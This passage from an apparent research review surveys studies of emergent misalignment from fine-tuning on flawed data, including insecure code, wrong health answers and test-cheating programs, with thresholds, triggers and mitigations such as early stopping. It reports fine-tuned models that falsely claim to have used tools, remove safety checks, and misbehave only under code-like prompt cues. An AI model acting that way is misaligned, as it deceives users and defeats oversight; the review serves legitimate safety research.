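In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in chemistry. They fine-tuned Qwen models on human answers from an online forum, using either the answer with the most votes or the one with the most downvotes. Both sets caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. Flawed content may explain the difference, although people also downvote answers for being rude or unhelpful. Flawed content cannot easily explain why the top-voted answers also caused misalignment.

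In the same study, fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for training questions and unrelated test questions. The two shifts were more alike when the questions had produced overlapping activity before training. So a model's response to an unrelated question after fine-tuning may depend partly on how similarly it represents that question and the training questions.

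Indirect evidence also suggests that scattered errors are less dangerous than consistent ones. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a dataset alone whether training on it would cause problems such as deception. A language model rated how far each dataset's flaws formed a coherent, deliberate pattern instead of scattered noise. A dataset's highest rating for any type of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of types that appeared after training. However, the researchers had written the flawed examples to display particular kinds of misbehaviour, so the study did not test accidental math errors either.

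The closest comparison to false-positive rationales may be code written to cheat its tests, although the rationales usually result from mistakes rather than cheating. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programs that passed their tests by altering them, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. None of the model's responses were misaligned on the main evaluation, but it more often claimed to have answered questions that required tools it lacked and more often removed safety checks when they got in the way of a goal.

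### Small shares of wrong data

Since real datasets mix sound and faulty examples, Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, and when 75 percent of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5 percent for both health and code, a share too low for the ordinary test to detect any misalignment. The team did not test mixtures of math answers.

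The 25 percent threshold is not directly comparable to the error rates in math datasets. In the health mixture, a quarter of the responses gave deliberately wrong advice, while a faulty math rationale may still consist mostly of sound steps.

The threshold also varies with the model and the test. When Hu and colleagues mixed 1 percent wrong medical answers into ordinary instruction data, one honesty score fell by 25 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the untuned models. On DeceptionBench, however, Llama's deception rate was lower with 5 percent wrong answers than with none. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement about mixing to the tests, because longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate.

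A model can also pass the usual test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the flawed part of its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained two OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked the usual questions with and without an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template:

| Model | Usual prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Python template, 20% insecure code | Python template, 90% insecure code |
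|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared with the template even when insecure code made up only 5 percent of the data.

### Stopping early and retraining on correct data

Ending training sooner may prevent emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one.

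The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment yet. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training at the right point avoided misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, it kept 75 and 87 percent. On medical data, early stopping avoided a similar spread of untruthful answers in 67 percent of cases. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as a model fitted its narrow training data more closely.

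The low number of affected models may not hold for other kinds of data. Wang and colleagues found that insecure code caused less misalignment than wrong advice, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that wrong math had a strong effect on a model with only 27 billion parameters. Early stopping may also be less practical for synthetic math data. A model can learn a behaviour such as writing insecure code within a few steps, but developers often train on hundreds of thousands of rationales because student models keep improving.

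Further training on correct data can reverse much of the effect. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four correct examples per step. Misaligned responses fell to 0.1 percent when the examples were secure code and to 0.5 percent when they were correct health advice. On a broader set of questions, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

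Retraining can also leave misbehaviour that the usual questions do not reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could then pass the usual test but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. A developer who has trained a model on wrong math solutions could check for this by asking everyday questions in the format of the training problems, such as by requesting a numbered solution with a final answer.
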